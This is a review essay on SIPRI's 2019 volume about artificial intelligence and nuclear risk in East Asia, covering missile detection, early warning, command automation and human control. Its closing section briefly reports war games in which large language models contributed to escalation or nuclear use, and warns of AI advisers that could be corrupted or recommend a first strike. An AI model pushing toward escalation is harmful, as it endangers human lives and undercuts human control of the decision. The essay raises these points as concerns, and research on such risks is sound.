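# SIPRI's 2019 volume on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk in East Asia

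## The volume, its authors and what they mean by strategic stability

In October 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of essays on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons in East Asia. Its thirteen contributors, from five countries, consider what happens to nuclear deterrence when armed forces rely more on computers to find targets, warn of attack, steer weapons and advise commanders. They use "artificial intelligence" loosely, for any technique that lets computers solve problems that only human minds could solve before. Their "nuclear weapon systems" include early warning, reconnaissance and command networks as well as warheads and missiles. They describe the technology as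 it was in 2018 and 2019.

The book is the second of three regional volumes from a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. The first volume, on Europe and North America, came out in May 2019, and the third was to cover South Asia. SIPRI's researchers wanted to know whether nuclear-armed states could enter an arms race over machine learning (software that derives its rules from data) and autonomy (a machine's ability to act without an operator), and how that would change the risk of nuclear war. SIPRI held four workshops for the project, in Stockholm, Beijing, Sri Lanka and New York (SIPRI 2019). *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the project's final report by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, draws on all four.

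Most of the East Asian essays began as talks at the Beijing workshop, which SIPRI ran with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations on 6–7 September 2018. More than 35 academics, diplomats, lawyers, officers and engineers came from China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In two sessions besides the panels, small groups invented crisis scenarios and worked out how military AI might make them worse and what could be done about it.

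Ten of the 13 authors were there. The 13 comprise five Chinese, three South Koreans, two Japanese, two Russians and one American, the editor Lora Saalman, who also wrote four of the 15 chapters and translated three of the Chinese essays into English. Nobody from North Korea took part, so the volume covers its programmes only through what a South Korean and a Chinese author could piece together from outside. All the contributors wrote in a personal capacity, which matters because Arie Koichi is a lieutenant colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, Nishida Michiru headed the disarmament unit of Japan's foreign ministry, and Liu Yangyue teaches at China's National University of Defense Technology. Their essays are evidence of how informed people in those countries argue, but only weak evidence of what any government has decided. When SIPRI (2020) launched the book in Seoul the following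 February, the panel consisted of Nishida, Saalman, the South Korean nuclear engineer Hwang Il-Soon and the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin.

### Deterrence by retaliation

A country that fears a nuclear attack has little hope of stopping every missile, but it can try to keep enough weapons intact to do the attacker unacceptable damage in reply. The weapons it expects to have left are its retaliatory force, or second-strike capability. They deter an attack only if the attacker believes enough of them would survive to do that damage.

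A large arsenal does not guarantee such a force. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union 120. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated in those years that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers that the US Air Force planned to move to overseas bases in a war. Michael Gerson describes this in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection from the US Army War College. The bombers would have stood close together beside their fuel, which would have invited a disarming first strike, an attack, nuclear or conventional, meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

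Wohlstetter called this balance "delicate". Strategists called the opposite "stable", a term borrowed from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. To make the balance stable, the United States kept some bombers always in the air, spread missiles among hardened silos and put others on submarines. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the theory, recalls in the same collection that senators asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviets were protecting their weapons too. McNamara answered that the Soviets would consider attacking only if they believed they were vulnerable to attack.

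That exchange contains the idea of crisis stability. In a confrontation, each government wonders whether the other is about to fire. If the side that fires first can destroy much of the other's force, waiting is dangerous, and each knows the other is making the same calculation. A crisis is stable when neither side has an incentive to strike first. Arms race stability means that neither has an incentive to build up its arsenal. James Acton, another contributor to Colby and Gerson, treats both kinds of instability as the same reaction at different speeds: a government that fears for its weapons can launch them within minutes, put them on alert within days, move them within months or build more over years. His example of the slower kind is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who sent missiles to Cuba partly because he learned in early 1962 that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the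 previous summer.

### The narrow definition

In the SIPRI volume, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Kozyulin both trace the formal meaning of strategic stability to a Soviet–US joint statement of 1 June 1990. Both take the term to mean a relationship in which neither power has reason to launch a nuclear first strike. Zolotarev (2017), in *Strategic Stability Revisited*, attributes this to each side's understanding that retaliation was inevitable and would cause unacceptable damage.

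That is a fair reading of the statement, which is more practical than either essay suggests. The statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library 1990) contains no formal definition and uses neither "crisis stability" nor "arms race stability", though Kozyulin says that the parties raised both in the negotiations. The two governments agreed that future talks should emphasize "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike", weapons likely to survive an attack, and fewer warheads per missile. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one or two incoming warheads can destroy all ten.

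The SIPRI project took its working definition of strategic stability from Podvig (2012), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces. He defines it as a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. SIPRI added that the threat to the deterrent might be nuclear, conventional, cyber or otherwise unconventional.

It is an odd source to choose, since Podvig wrote the sentence to attack the concept. He thought it was too elastic to be useful and an obstacle to disarmament. He points out that in the early 1980s, US intelligence estimated that the surviving weapons of any one of the three American forces (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) could destroy about 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value, and Washington still worried that this was too little. A Soviet document from later in the decade put Moscow's own retaliation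 at about 80 targets in the United States and treated that as enough. In his view, governments decide how much is enough based on the weapons they have.

The definition remains valid despite the objection, but one should expect something different from it. If stability consists in confidence, a government can lose that confidence because of an AI system that works badly or that an opponent has only announced.

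### Cai's complex strategic stability

Cai, who wrote the longest essay in Saalman's volume, considers the narrow definition inadequate today. She argues that nuclear weapons protect a country's central territory from large-scale attack but do little for its other interests, so any account of its security has to include conventional forces. More states can also affect the strategic balance now, because nuclear weapons have spread beyond the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, conventional weapons can serve some of the same purposes, and smaller states can disturb the balance through AI or cyberattack.

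She therefore proposes "complex strategic stability", a balance among many states that covers their relations as a whole, not only nuclear ones. It depends on technical factors (the quantity and quality of weapons, and now AI), behavioural factors (how states use their power, which can magnify or reduce its effect) and institutional factors (the rules that develop from their interactions).

She argues that AI can alter this balance under three conditions. First, power must be shifting and stability fragile; she cites the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defences since 1972. Second, governments must put their faith in technology, a habit she calls instrumental rationalism and blames on cold war thinking, mutual distrust and the belief that a rising power and an established one must clash. Third, stability must depend on more than nuclear weapons. This last condition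 repeats her definition of stability, so her argument that AI matters rests partly on how she defines the term.

Cai then describes five pathways by which AI acts on stability:

1. It changes nuclear forces themselves. Better missile tracking can reassure two rivals by making each more visible to the other, but a flaw or a hacker in the same software could set off a nuclear war.
2. It strengthens conventional forces. A command system could simulate a battle beforehand, attach probabilities to the outcomes and recommend where to put troops.
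3. It spreads through a country's whole economy and society. The leader in AI might take everything. Latecomers also catch up faster, though: Cai measures the gap between Britain and China at the start of the First Opium War in decades if not centuries, and the lag in smartphones or cashless payment in a year or two.
4. It makes behaviour riskier. Someone hacks a reconnaissance drone, it crashes, and the country it was watching takes the crash for a provocation.
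5. It creates anxiety. Governments afraid of falling behind pursue advantage instead of stability, and stop sharing the information that might calm the others.

Many of the applications on her list pull both ways. Her overall judgement is that AI will do harm in most cases.

### Does the wider definition help?

The broader reading of strategic stability at least has official backing. Cai relies on a 2016 joint statement in which China and Russia rejected a purely military one. The two governments have continued to address the subject, most recently in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), in which they also saw a need for further cooperation on military AI, according to Interfax (2025). Chinese scholars had their own reason to be dissatisfied with the older concept. Much of their literature, Acton notes,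 treats symmetry as integral to stability, and American and Chinese power were far from symmetrical.

The best argument for a broad view of strategic stability comes from East Asia. One participant in the Beijing workshop said that every state in the region could count as the equivalent of a nuclear power, because even those without nuclear weapons affect the balance. Japan and South Korea are at the forefront of missile defence, and both rely on extended deterrence, the US promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Arie worries that AI in conventional and nuclear forces could weaken that promise, and wants both countries included in any consultations.

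The narrow definition covers some of this because it counts conventional threats to a nuclear deterrent. A South Korean missile able to hit a North Korean launcher therefore falls within it. The definition does not cover whether Japan or South Korea feels safe, since neither has its own nuclear deterrent.

Cai's definition can account for that, but its breadth makes stability hard to measure. Acton cites Edward Warner, a US arms control negotiator, who distinguishes three uses of the term: no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them; no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states; and, most broadly, peaceful and harmonious relations across a region or the world. Cai's definition is close to the third. C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, who defend a broad definition in Colby and Gerson's volume, concede that nobody can reliably measure where the world stands between stable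 and unstable, and that the best anyone can do is make "an educated guess".

The five pathways have the same problem. If AI surveillance made two armies more visible to each other while the AI industry widened the gap between their economies, stability would rise along one pathway and fall along another, and Cai does not say how to weigh one against the other. It is hard to think of an observation that would show complex stability rising or falling overall.

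Acton also complains that a broad definition of strategic stability obscures trade-offs. Some American strategists would like adversaries to fear a disarming strike, on the theory that this makes them less likely to use nuclear weapons for blackmail. The same fear gives those adversaries a reason to fire early. In narrow terms, the policy gives up some crisis stability for more deterrence, and people can debate whether that is worthwhile. A single term for both effects makes it hard even to state the disagreement.

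Under the narrow definition, outsiders can also look for signs of instability. A government that doubts its retaliatory force will tend to raise alert levels, disperse its missiles or build more of them. These steps are evidence but not proof, because states expand their arsenals for other reasons too. "Complex stability" does not provide this kind of evidence. Cai's scheme is more useful as a checklist, with each pathway tested separately.

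### An equalizer, or a means of dominance

Drawing on the essays, Saalman argues that weaker states see AI as the ultimate equalizer, a way to make up for small arsenals, poor early warning and slow human reactions. They also fear that AI would cement stronger states' dominance and encourage provocation, up to a disarming first strike. Both the hope and the fear give them reason to adopt the technology early. The result is a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself look threatening to others.

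Her contributors give reasons for both beliefs. Cai argues that strong states depend more on advanced networks and so lose more when someone attacks them, and that a medium-sized country with good technology may gain most from autonomous cyberweapons. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, thinks that AI lowers stability when only one cyber power has it, but that a rival with the same capability can restore mutual deterrence. Li is more pessimistic about nuclear weapons, where he expects AI to favour the side that is already ahead. He also expects it to threaten "first-strike uncertainty", an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. Chinese deterrence is said to rest on this doubt. Saalman finds a related worry in both China and Russia, that a warning system will fail to detect a real attack (a false negative).

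The thesis is plausible as an account of perceptions, drawn from a dozen essays and a two-day meeting, but it is unfinished as a forecast, because AI cannot both even out a contest and favour one side in it. Its effect must depend largely on the task. Malicious code needs little equipment, but hunting mobile missiles takes satellites and drones to find them and accurate weapons to follow up. Saalman herself describes AI as an enhancement of systems that often exist already, so the country with more of those systems should have the advantage in that hunt. Jiang Tianjiao of Shanghai International Studies University suspects that people have exaggerated AI's strategic role altogether, as he thinks they did with cyber technology.

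## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

The most direct argument in Saalman's volume that AI could make nuclear war more likely is Li Xiang's. It concerns China's mobile missiles and has five steps:

1. The United States has far more nuclear weapons than China, and better ones. China therefore relies on a small retaliatory force of missiles on mobile launchers, which it can move and hide.
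2. This force deters through first-strike uncertainty, because Washington cannot be sure of destroying every launcher.
3. AI could help the United States work out how China deploys the missiles, which routes they take and where they would launch from. The uncertainty would then disappear.
4. To keep its deterrent credible, China would have to put its nuclear weapons on higher alert.
5. Both governments would then lean towards striking first, and the risk of nuclear war would rise.

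Li also expects AI to improve missile defence by recognising targets, calculating their paths and judging whether an interceptor has done enough damage. A defence too weak to stop China's whole force might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

### How much an attacker would have to know

The third step is so demanding that reconnaissance could improve a great deal and still leave an attacker in doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 50 mobile launchers and that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent, and on average five launchers survive. If the chance per launcher rises to 95 per cent, the attacker destroys all of them about 8 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 60 per cent of the time.

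The calculation assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', and Li's worry is strongest where this is not so. If software detected the rule China follows in moving its missiles, it would expose many of them at once. This dependence can also help the defender, because camouflage that fools the software in one valley will probably fool it in the next. The attacker would then have to judge whether the whole method works, which it could not fully test in peacetime.

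### The Missouri study

Li's main evidence is an experiment at the University of Missouri. As Li describes it, researchers trained a program on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile positions. The program then found Chinese sites with about 90 per cent accuracy in 42 minutes, a task that would have taken a person nearly 60 hours.

In the original paper, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) did assemble a worldwide collection of about 2,200 sites, but they trained the networks for China on fewer than 100 Chinese examples. Their chosen network examined 19.6 million small, overlapping images covering about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China. A second program grouped its detections into about 2,100 candidate locations and ranked them. Four people with no experience of image analysis then checked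 the candidates. The 42 minutes is the average time they took, which was about 81 times faster than searching the same area by eye.

The 90 per cent figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of reported sites that were real with the share of real sites that the searchers found. People searching without the software scored almost the same. In the experiment, the software greatly reduced the work of searching, which matters to an intelligence agency with more pictures than its analysts can examine, but it did not reveal sites that people could not see.

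Surface-to-air missile sites are also much easier to find than a hidden nuclear missile. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, often with a road connecting them. Marcum and colleagues identified sites by this layout because crews often move the launchers between sites, take them on exercises or store them in nearby buildings. A picture of an empty site cannot show whether the site is still in use. The network could find places where missiles might be, but a disarming first strike depends on knowing where they are at that moment.

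The same group later partly closed this gap. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. The launch-vehicle detector recognised more than 99 per cent of the launch vehicles in labelled test images. A newer network reduced the candidate sites in south-eastern China from about 2,100 to 354 without missing any of the 16 known sites.

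However, they ran the launcher and missile detectors only at these candidate sites. Narrowing a search in this way can reduce false alarms. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. At that rate, a search of all of China would produce more than 80 million errors. Software can first find a fixed site and then search it closely, but it has no such starting point for a launcher parked in a forest. Li concedes that the Missouri method had trouble with camouflaged positions.

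A further problem is that Li bases the argument on AI's skill with still images, but launchers can move. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in the roughly half hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, so the attacker has to find it, keep it in view and redirect a weapon if it moves.

None of this refutes Li. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the Missouri error rates are a poor guide to what an intelligence agency can do in 2026. An agency would also not search all of China. It could start with known bases and the roads and bridges that can bear a heavy launcher, then add radar images, intercepted signals and years of data on past movements. AI is well suited to combining such clues. But better image recognition cannot detect a launcher that is outside a sensor's view or inside a tunnel.

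Recent public research has not settled whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI in June 2025, warn that autonomy in conventional weapons able to attack nuclear forces may threaten retaliatory forces, but they report no demonstration that anyone can track a whole mobile force. They also think AI is especially likely to add to the danger if either side comes to believe that it makes an attack more likely to succeed. If so, China could raise its alert level because it feared American reconnaissance, even if the reconnaissance did not work, which means Li's fourth step does not require the third to be true.

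### Submarines

Li makes a similar argument about submarines that carry nuclear missiles. AI can help collect and process the sounds navies use to identify submarines, and unmanned underwater vehicles can get close enough to detect them. Both would make missile submarines easier to find and so weaken their value as a deterrent.

China would find it hard to absorb such a loss. In her concluding chapter, Saalman reports that Chinese experts consider the country's nuclear submarines already vulnerable, because their propulsion is relatively noisy and the South China Sea is shallow. Unmanned vessels would make the submarines more vulnerable.

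Li cites a December 2018 request from the US Office of Naval Research as evidence that the United States is working on this. The request sought research on how physical changes in the ocean affect how sound travels, including expeditions to gather data, and on using machine learning to analyse large collections of ocean and acoustic data. It is good evidence of interest, but it includes no detection range or results from a trial at sea.

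In a conventional war, a navy hunting attack submarines might sink a missile submarine by mistake, and the country that owned it might take the sinking for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Li argues that AI could reduce this risk by identifying which kind of submarine the navy had found.

The benefit exists only if the navy hunting submarines wants to spare those that carry nuclear missiles. The same information would help a navy that wanted to sink them, and the submarines' owner could not tell which its opponent intended. Even a navy that wanted to spare them would have to trust the software's classification in a noisy sea, perhaps with minutes to decide. Chernavskikh and Palayer list misidentification among the ways military AI could cause unintended escalation.

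### Surveillance as reassurance

Cai Cuihong's table of AI's effects on nuclear forces, drawn partly from Nishida Michiru's workshop talk, includes two possible results of better surveillance. It could increase mutual confidence, but it could also raise the risk, real or perceived, of a conventional strike on a country's nuclear forces. Cai expects China and Russia to be more exposed to this risk than others because they rely mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles, though she describes the necessary technology as extremely difficult to develop.

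Nishida argues that surveillance of an opponent's nuclear forces should count as stabilising in itself because it increases transparency. In his view, it becomes destabilising once the observer also has weapons that could carry out a disarming strike. His example is Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a US programme for long-range conventional weapons that could hit their targets quickly. He thinks a ban on such weapons is nearly impossible, so he would limit their number.

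This distinction is useful, but the United States already has many accurate weapons, so its surveillance of China will rarely be harmless. The age of the information may be a better way to tell reassuring surveillance from threatening surveillance. A count of launchers every few months may be enough to check compliance with a treaty, while planning an attack requires knowing where each launcher was within the last few minutes.

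Keeping even the number of its missiles secret helps protect a small nuclear power, because an attacker that does not know the number cannot be sure a first strike has destroyed them all. Arie Koichi also thinks AI could help to verify treaties, but only if the nuclear-armed states shared what they learned and disclosed data about their own forces. He believes that would take more trust than they have.

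### What the weaker side can do

Li thinks a weaker nuclear power has ways to respond. It can use AI to study the patterns of reconnaissance satellites and plan its missiles' movements around them. It can improve camouflage, deception and interference with sensors, make its submarines quieter and send them over a wider area. It can also equip its missiles with better decoys to get past missile defences.

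These suggestions weaken the fourth step of Li's argument. If China can restore its first-strike uncertainty by hiding its missiles better, it does not have to put them on higher alert. It might do both, and a government in a hurry might find it quicker to raise the alert level. But the outcome depends on whether China can hide its missiles better than an adversary can find them, which Li does not try to predict.

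China has also built more weapons. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found three large fields of missile silos under construction in the north and west of the country. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in mid-2024, roughly three times its estimate for 2020. Silos are easy to see, but they protect the force by adding hard targets that an attacker would have to destroy. An empty silo can serve this purpose as well as a full one if the attacker cannot tell which silos hold missiles.

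Li's account of China as a country with a small nuclear force that it fears could be discovered is therefore less accurate than it was in 2019. The expansion is consistent with that fear, but American missile defences and the wider rivalry with Washington could explain it even if AI played no part. Silos also raise the problem of alert levels again in a different form, since a country may be tempted to launch on warning when the location of its missiles is known.

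### Hypersonic glide vehicles

China can also try to get past missile defences with hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket carries the vehicle to the edge of space and releases it. The vehicle then glides at more than five times the speed of sound and steers during flight, which makes its path harder to predict than that of an ordinary ballistic warhead. The forces on it change quickly, and engineers cannot calculate them all in advance. A neural network, a form of machine learning, can estimate some of the unknown quantities and help correct the steering.

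Saalman reviewed more than 300 Chinese articles on this work, building on a database of 3,000 papers. Only one dealt explicitly with intercepting glide vehicles. Almost all the rest were about making them fly better and penetrate defences, whereas a decade earlier Chinese authors had concentrated on countermeasures. She concludes that China is moving towards a more offensive military posture, regardless of its official doctrine.

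The articles offer some direct support for this. In one from 2018, five Chinese engineers justify glide vehicles as a way to penetrate the defences around aircraft carrier groups and command centres, which are targets in a conventional war. But the number of articles is weaker evidence than it looks. A collection of papers about controlling glide vehicles will contain few about shooting them down, and work on interception may appear under other headings or remain secret. University engineers also choose problems that they can solve and publish.

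The larger difficulty is that a retaliatory missile also has to penetrate defences. The fewer missiles China expects to have left after an attack, the more it needs each one to get through. Li recommends better penetration for this reason. A glide vehicle can be used for a first strike or for retaliation, and the technical papers do not show which China intends.

Saalman also infers from the articles that the vehicles have more than regional range, because over a third of the articles concern "near-space" vehicles and some discuss "global approximation". Neither term indicates how far a missile can fly. Near space is an altitude, and in writing about neural networks "global approximation" normally means the ability to fit a mathematical function across all its inputs. Her conclusion has better support from a 2021 test in which, according to US officials, a Chinese system travelled around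 the world before releasing a glide vehicle.

Her argument about payloads is stronger. Russia emphasised nuclear warheads for its glide vehicles and the United States emphasised conventional ones, while China left open which type its DF-ZF would carry. The same uncertainty applies to other Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26. If a launcher might be dual-capable, an American search for conventional missiles will also find nuclear ones, and an attack on the conventional missiles may destroy nuclear ones too. China could then mistake the attack for the start of a disarming strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement, and expect AI to make its existing dangers worse.

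### Korea and the American allies

Li's argument applies more strongly to North Korea than to China. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, little more than the area that the Missouri network searched, whereas the network searched an area equal to less than 1 per cent of China. North Korea also has fewer missiles to hide. Arie argues that advances in sensors, data processing and communications have already made these missiles much more vulnerable, and that AI will continue the trend. He writes that in extreme circumstances North Korea might be tempted to use them for fear of losing them.

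He points to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to identify objects in drone video. Press reports said it was exploring ways to find an enemy's nuclear missiles. Su Fei, a Chinese researcher who studies both Koreas, describes a South Korean army unit, Dronebot Jeontudan, whose main task would be to watch North Korea's nuclear and missile sites. In a conflict, it could also attack with large numbers of drones. Su thinks the unit could weaken North Korea's deterrent, depending on how well it worked.

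In 2019 there was reason to doubt that AI would be good at exposing hidden nuclear forces. Hwang Ji-Hwan, a political scientist at the University of Seoul, thought South Korea's military use of machine learning was at an early stage, lacking money, data, experts and anything comparable to Project Maven. North Korea appeared further behind. Its known work included a program that played the board game Go, a speech-recognition system and a university paper on classifying sounds that followed earlier Canadian research. Su also thought that technical limits kept the nuclear risk from AI small for the time being.

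But North Korea's weakness in AI does little to reduce the risk that it would fire early. Arie's scenario requires only that opponents can find North Korea's missiles, or that North Korea's leaders think they can, and the United States could supply much of the capability South Korea lacked. The temptation to fire early also has causes that predate AI. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that permits nuclear use when it judges an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces to be imminent, which gives a legal basis to what Arie described as a temptation in extreme circumstances.

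Both Koreas have continued to develop drones. South Korea established a joint drone command in 2023, and North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones. Such announcements show what the two governments want others to believe, but they provide little evidence of whether their drones could find a concealed launcher.

Arie bases his case for consulting Japan and South Korea on these risks. He expects both countries to want to know how extended deterrence would work once China, Russia and the United States had all put AI into their nuclear forces, but he does not explain in detail how AI would undermine it. His stronger point is about missile defence, in which both countries take part. A system with AI might stop North Korean missiles more efficiently, but China and Russia could fear that it would stop theirs too. Arie therefore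 wants experts from every country with a stake in the region's security to work through possible crises together.

The volume contains little about Japan's own military AI. Saalman observed that its Japanese contributors, like other Japanese experts at the workshops, concentrated on arms control in general and on China, Russia and the United States. She found this understandable given their official and military positions, but could not tell whether it reflected worry about the American commitment, reluctance to discuss Japan's military AI, or how far that work had progressed. Japan has since become somewhat more open. In July 2024 its defence ministry published its first basic policy on the use of AI, whose priorities include detecting and identifying targets.

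## Early warning, command and cyberattack

Missiles that survive an attack are little use as a deterrent if their owner does not learn of the attack or cannot order a reply. Early-warning systems detect attacks, while nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, computers and communications through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. A warning system can miss a real attack (a false negative) or raise an alarm when there is none (a false positive).

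Saalman argues that US military analysts mostly fear false positives, whether accidental or deliberately triggered, while Chinese analysts are more afraid of false negatives, above all a fast, stealthy and precise strike that their sensors would miss. She thinks this fear of a missed attack could lead China to automate more of its warning and command systems and to adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands.

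Her chapter draws on 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books, which concentrate on detecting equipment faults, training and simulation, and processing sensor data. She considers none of this work destabilising in itself. Better reconnaissance and more reliable weapons might even make China less nervous about a surprise attack. However, she supports the contrast between the two countries by citing "official and unofficial documents" in general. She does not say how many of the 904 texts discuss false negatives, and offers no similar survey of American writing.

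The contrast is plausible, since a country with a small arsenal has more to lose by missing an attack, but it is probably too simple. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report that Saalman co-wrote, notes that the United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning. It would have little reason to keep that option if it feared only false alarms.

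Saalman's argument also needs a step between fearing false negatives and adopting launch on warning, because a country cannot launch on a warning it never receives. A government that distrusts its sensors has good reason to rely on missiles that can survive an unseen attack, as China did with its mobile launchers. China would first have to improve its sensors, and AI could help by comparing faint signals from many radars and satellites faster than people can. Once warning seemed quick and reliable, launch on warning would become feasible, and the fear of missing an attack would become a reason to make the warning system more sensitive.

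### The price of a more sensitive alarm

These figures are illustrative and do not come from the volume. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000, so 20 million periods would contain about 200 attacks. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods. If its operators make it more sensitive, it detects 99.5 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods. They could instead build two independent copies of the original system and act only when both raise the alarm.

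| Arrangement | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 198 | 2 | 20,000 | about 1% |
| More sensitive system | 199 | 1 | 200,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two systems that must agree | 196 | 4 | 20 | about 91% |

The more sensitive system detects one more attack but also raises 180,000 more false alarms. Even the original system, which makes few mistakes, produces about a hundred false alarms for every real one, because attacks are rare.

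Requiring two systems to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but doubles the number of missed attacks, so a government worried about missing an attack may resist it. The reduction in false alarms depends on the systems failing for unrelated reasons. If one AI program interpreted the data from both, a flaw in the program could cause the same mistake in both.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system is real about 91 per cent of the time, and one from the more sensitive system about half the time. Officers are right to take alarms more seriously when war is likely, but nobody can measure that likelihood, and a leader who overestimates it will find a false alarm convincing.

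Better AI software might reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time, which would address both American and Chinese fears. But it would be hard to tell whether it had done so. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data. Engineers can use missile tests and simulated attacks, but a real attacker would try to look different from both, so a claim that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks would be partly a guess.

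### Petrov's decision

Li Xiang's main evidence for keeping people in charge is a Soviet false alarm. On 26 September 1983 the satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

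Li accepts that human judgement is not always reliable, but concludes that people must keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons, both to cope with uncertainty and to take responsibility for their use. Petrov's decision supports this because he used knowledge that was not in the satellite data. In the illustration's terms, he started from a low estimate of the chance of attack and did not abandon it because of one alarm.

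Petrov's is still a single case, and another officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine. His reasoning would also work badly against the attack that worries Chinese analysts, a precise strike on a small nuclear force. The small number of incoming weapons reported reassured him, but such a strike might use only a few.

Li also cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system that he says would launch missiles automatically when its sensors detected a nuclear attack. Most historical accounts say instead that a crew in a bunker would make the final decision if the system registered nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. If they are right, Dead Hand is a poor example of full automation, but it shows how a machine can reduce a human decision to a single choice under terrible conditions.

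Li insists on human control, but Saalman finds that Chinese technical writing hardly discusses it. Saalman interprets this omission as neglect of the harm that AI might do to military command. It may simply reflect a difference between engineers and strategists, since an engineer writing about how to steer a drone has no particular reason to discuss who may start a nuclear war. The only source Saalman cites at this point is a 2017 conference paper on data links for drones. The omission is therefore weak evidence about Chinese policy. It matters more if engineers are deciding, without saying so, how much time and information an officer in Petrov's position would have.

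### Strategic time pressure

Vadim Kozyulin uses "strategic time pressure" to mean the pressure to hand decisions to machines because faster data analysis and faster weapons leave people less time to decide. He expects people to hand over decisions gradually. At first an operator tells a machine what to do at every point on its route. Later the software works out how to get from one point to the next, and finally the operator gives it only an objective, such as securing an area.

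Kozyulin compares the result to the stock market, where people set priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. A future commander might only choose between scenarios that AI had prepared and press a start button. The comparison illustrates the loss of human involvement well, but a nuclear force, unlike a trading firm, doesn't get the daily practice that would soon reveal a bad program.

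Russian and American participants at the Beijing workshop observed that faster analysis can also relieve the pressure. If software can check an alarm in one minute instead of six, leaders gain five minutes to decide during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. They lose those minutes if an opponent deploys faster missiles, or if their own armed forces start expecting an earlier decision. The same participants warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

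The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan showed how little time a nuclear-armed state can have to assess an attack. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in making India look reckless. The missiles reportedly used AI for guidance, but the urgency came mostly from their speed and the short distance. Su and colleagues still think the episode gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response.

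### An AI adviser on nuclear use

Arie Koichi and Nishida Michiru both consider an AI system that advises leaders on whether to use nuclear weapons. Arie thinks AI, as it surpasses human performance, could support such decisions better than human advisers. But an enemy could hack the system, corrupt its training data or feed it false information. Arie also warns that even a system that works properly might recommend nuclear weapons because they offered the best chance of winning a conventional standoff.

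Nishida views the trusted adviser more favourably. He ranks military uses of AI from offensive to defensive and places it at the defensive end, because it could prevent launches caused by accident or bad information. He supports moderate use of such systems, preferably with an agreement not to attack or hack them.

Arie's last point is a serious problem for Nishida's ranking, since a system that recommends using nuclear weapons first is hardly defensive. Nishida's argument works best for a system with a narrow task, such as alerting an officer that an alarm looks like reflected sunlight. Whether an alarm is real is a question of fact, but how to respond depends on what a government values and is willing to risk, and a designer would have to build some answer to that into the software.

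Later research gives some support to Arie. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games as evidence that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could contribute directly to escalation or nuclear use. The results depend heavily on the scenario and the instructions, so they do not show how a purpose-built military system would behave. They are still a reason to doubt that good performance on other tasks would carry over to decisions about escalation and nuclear use.

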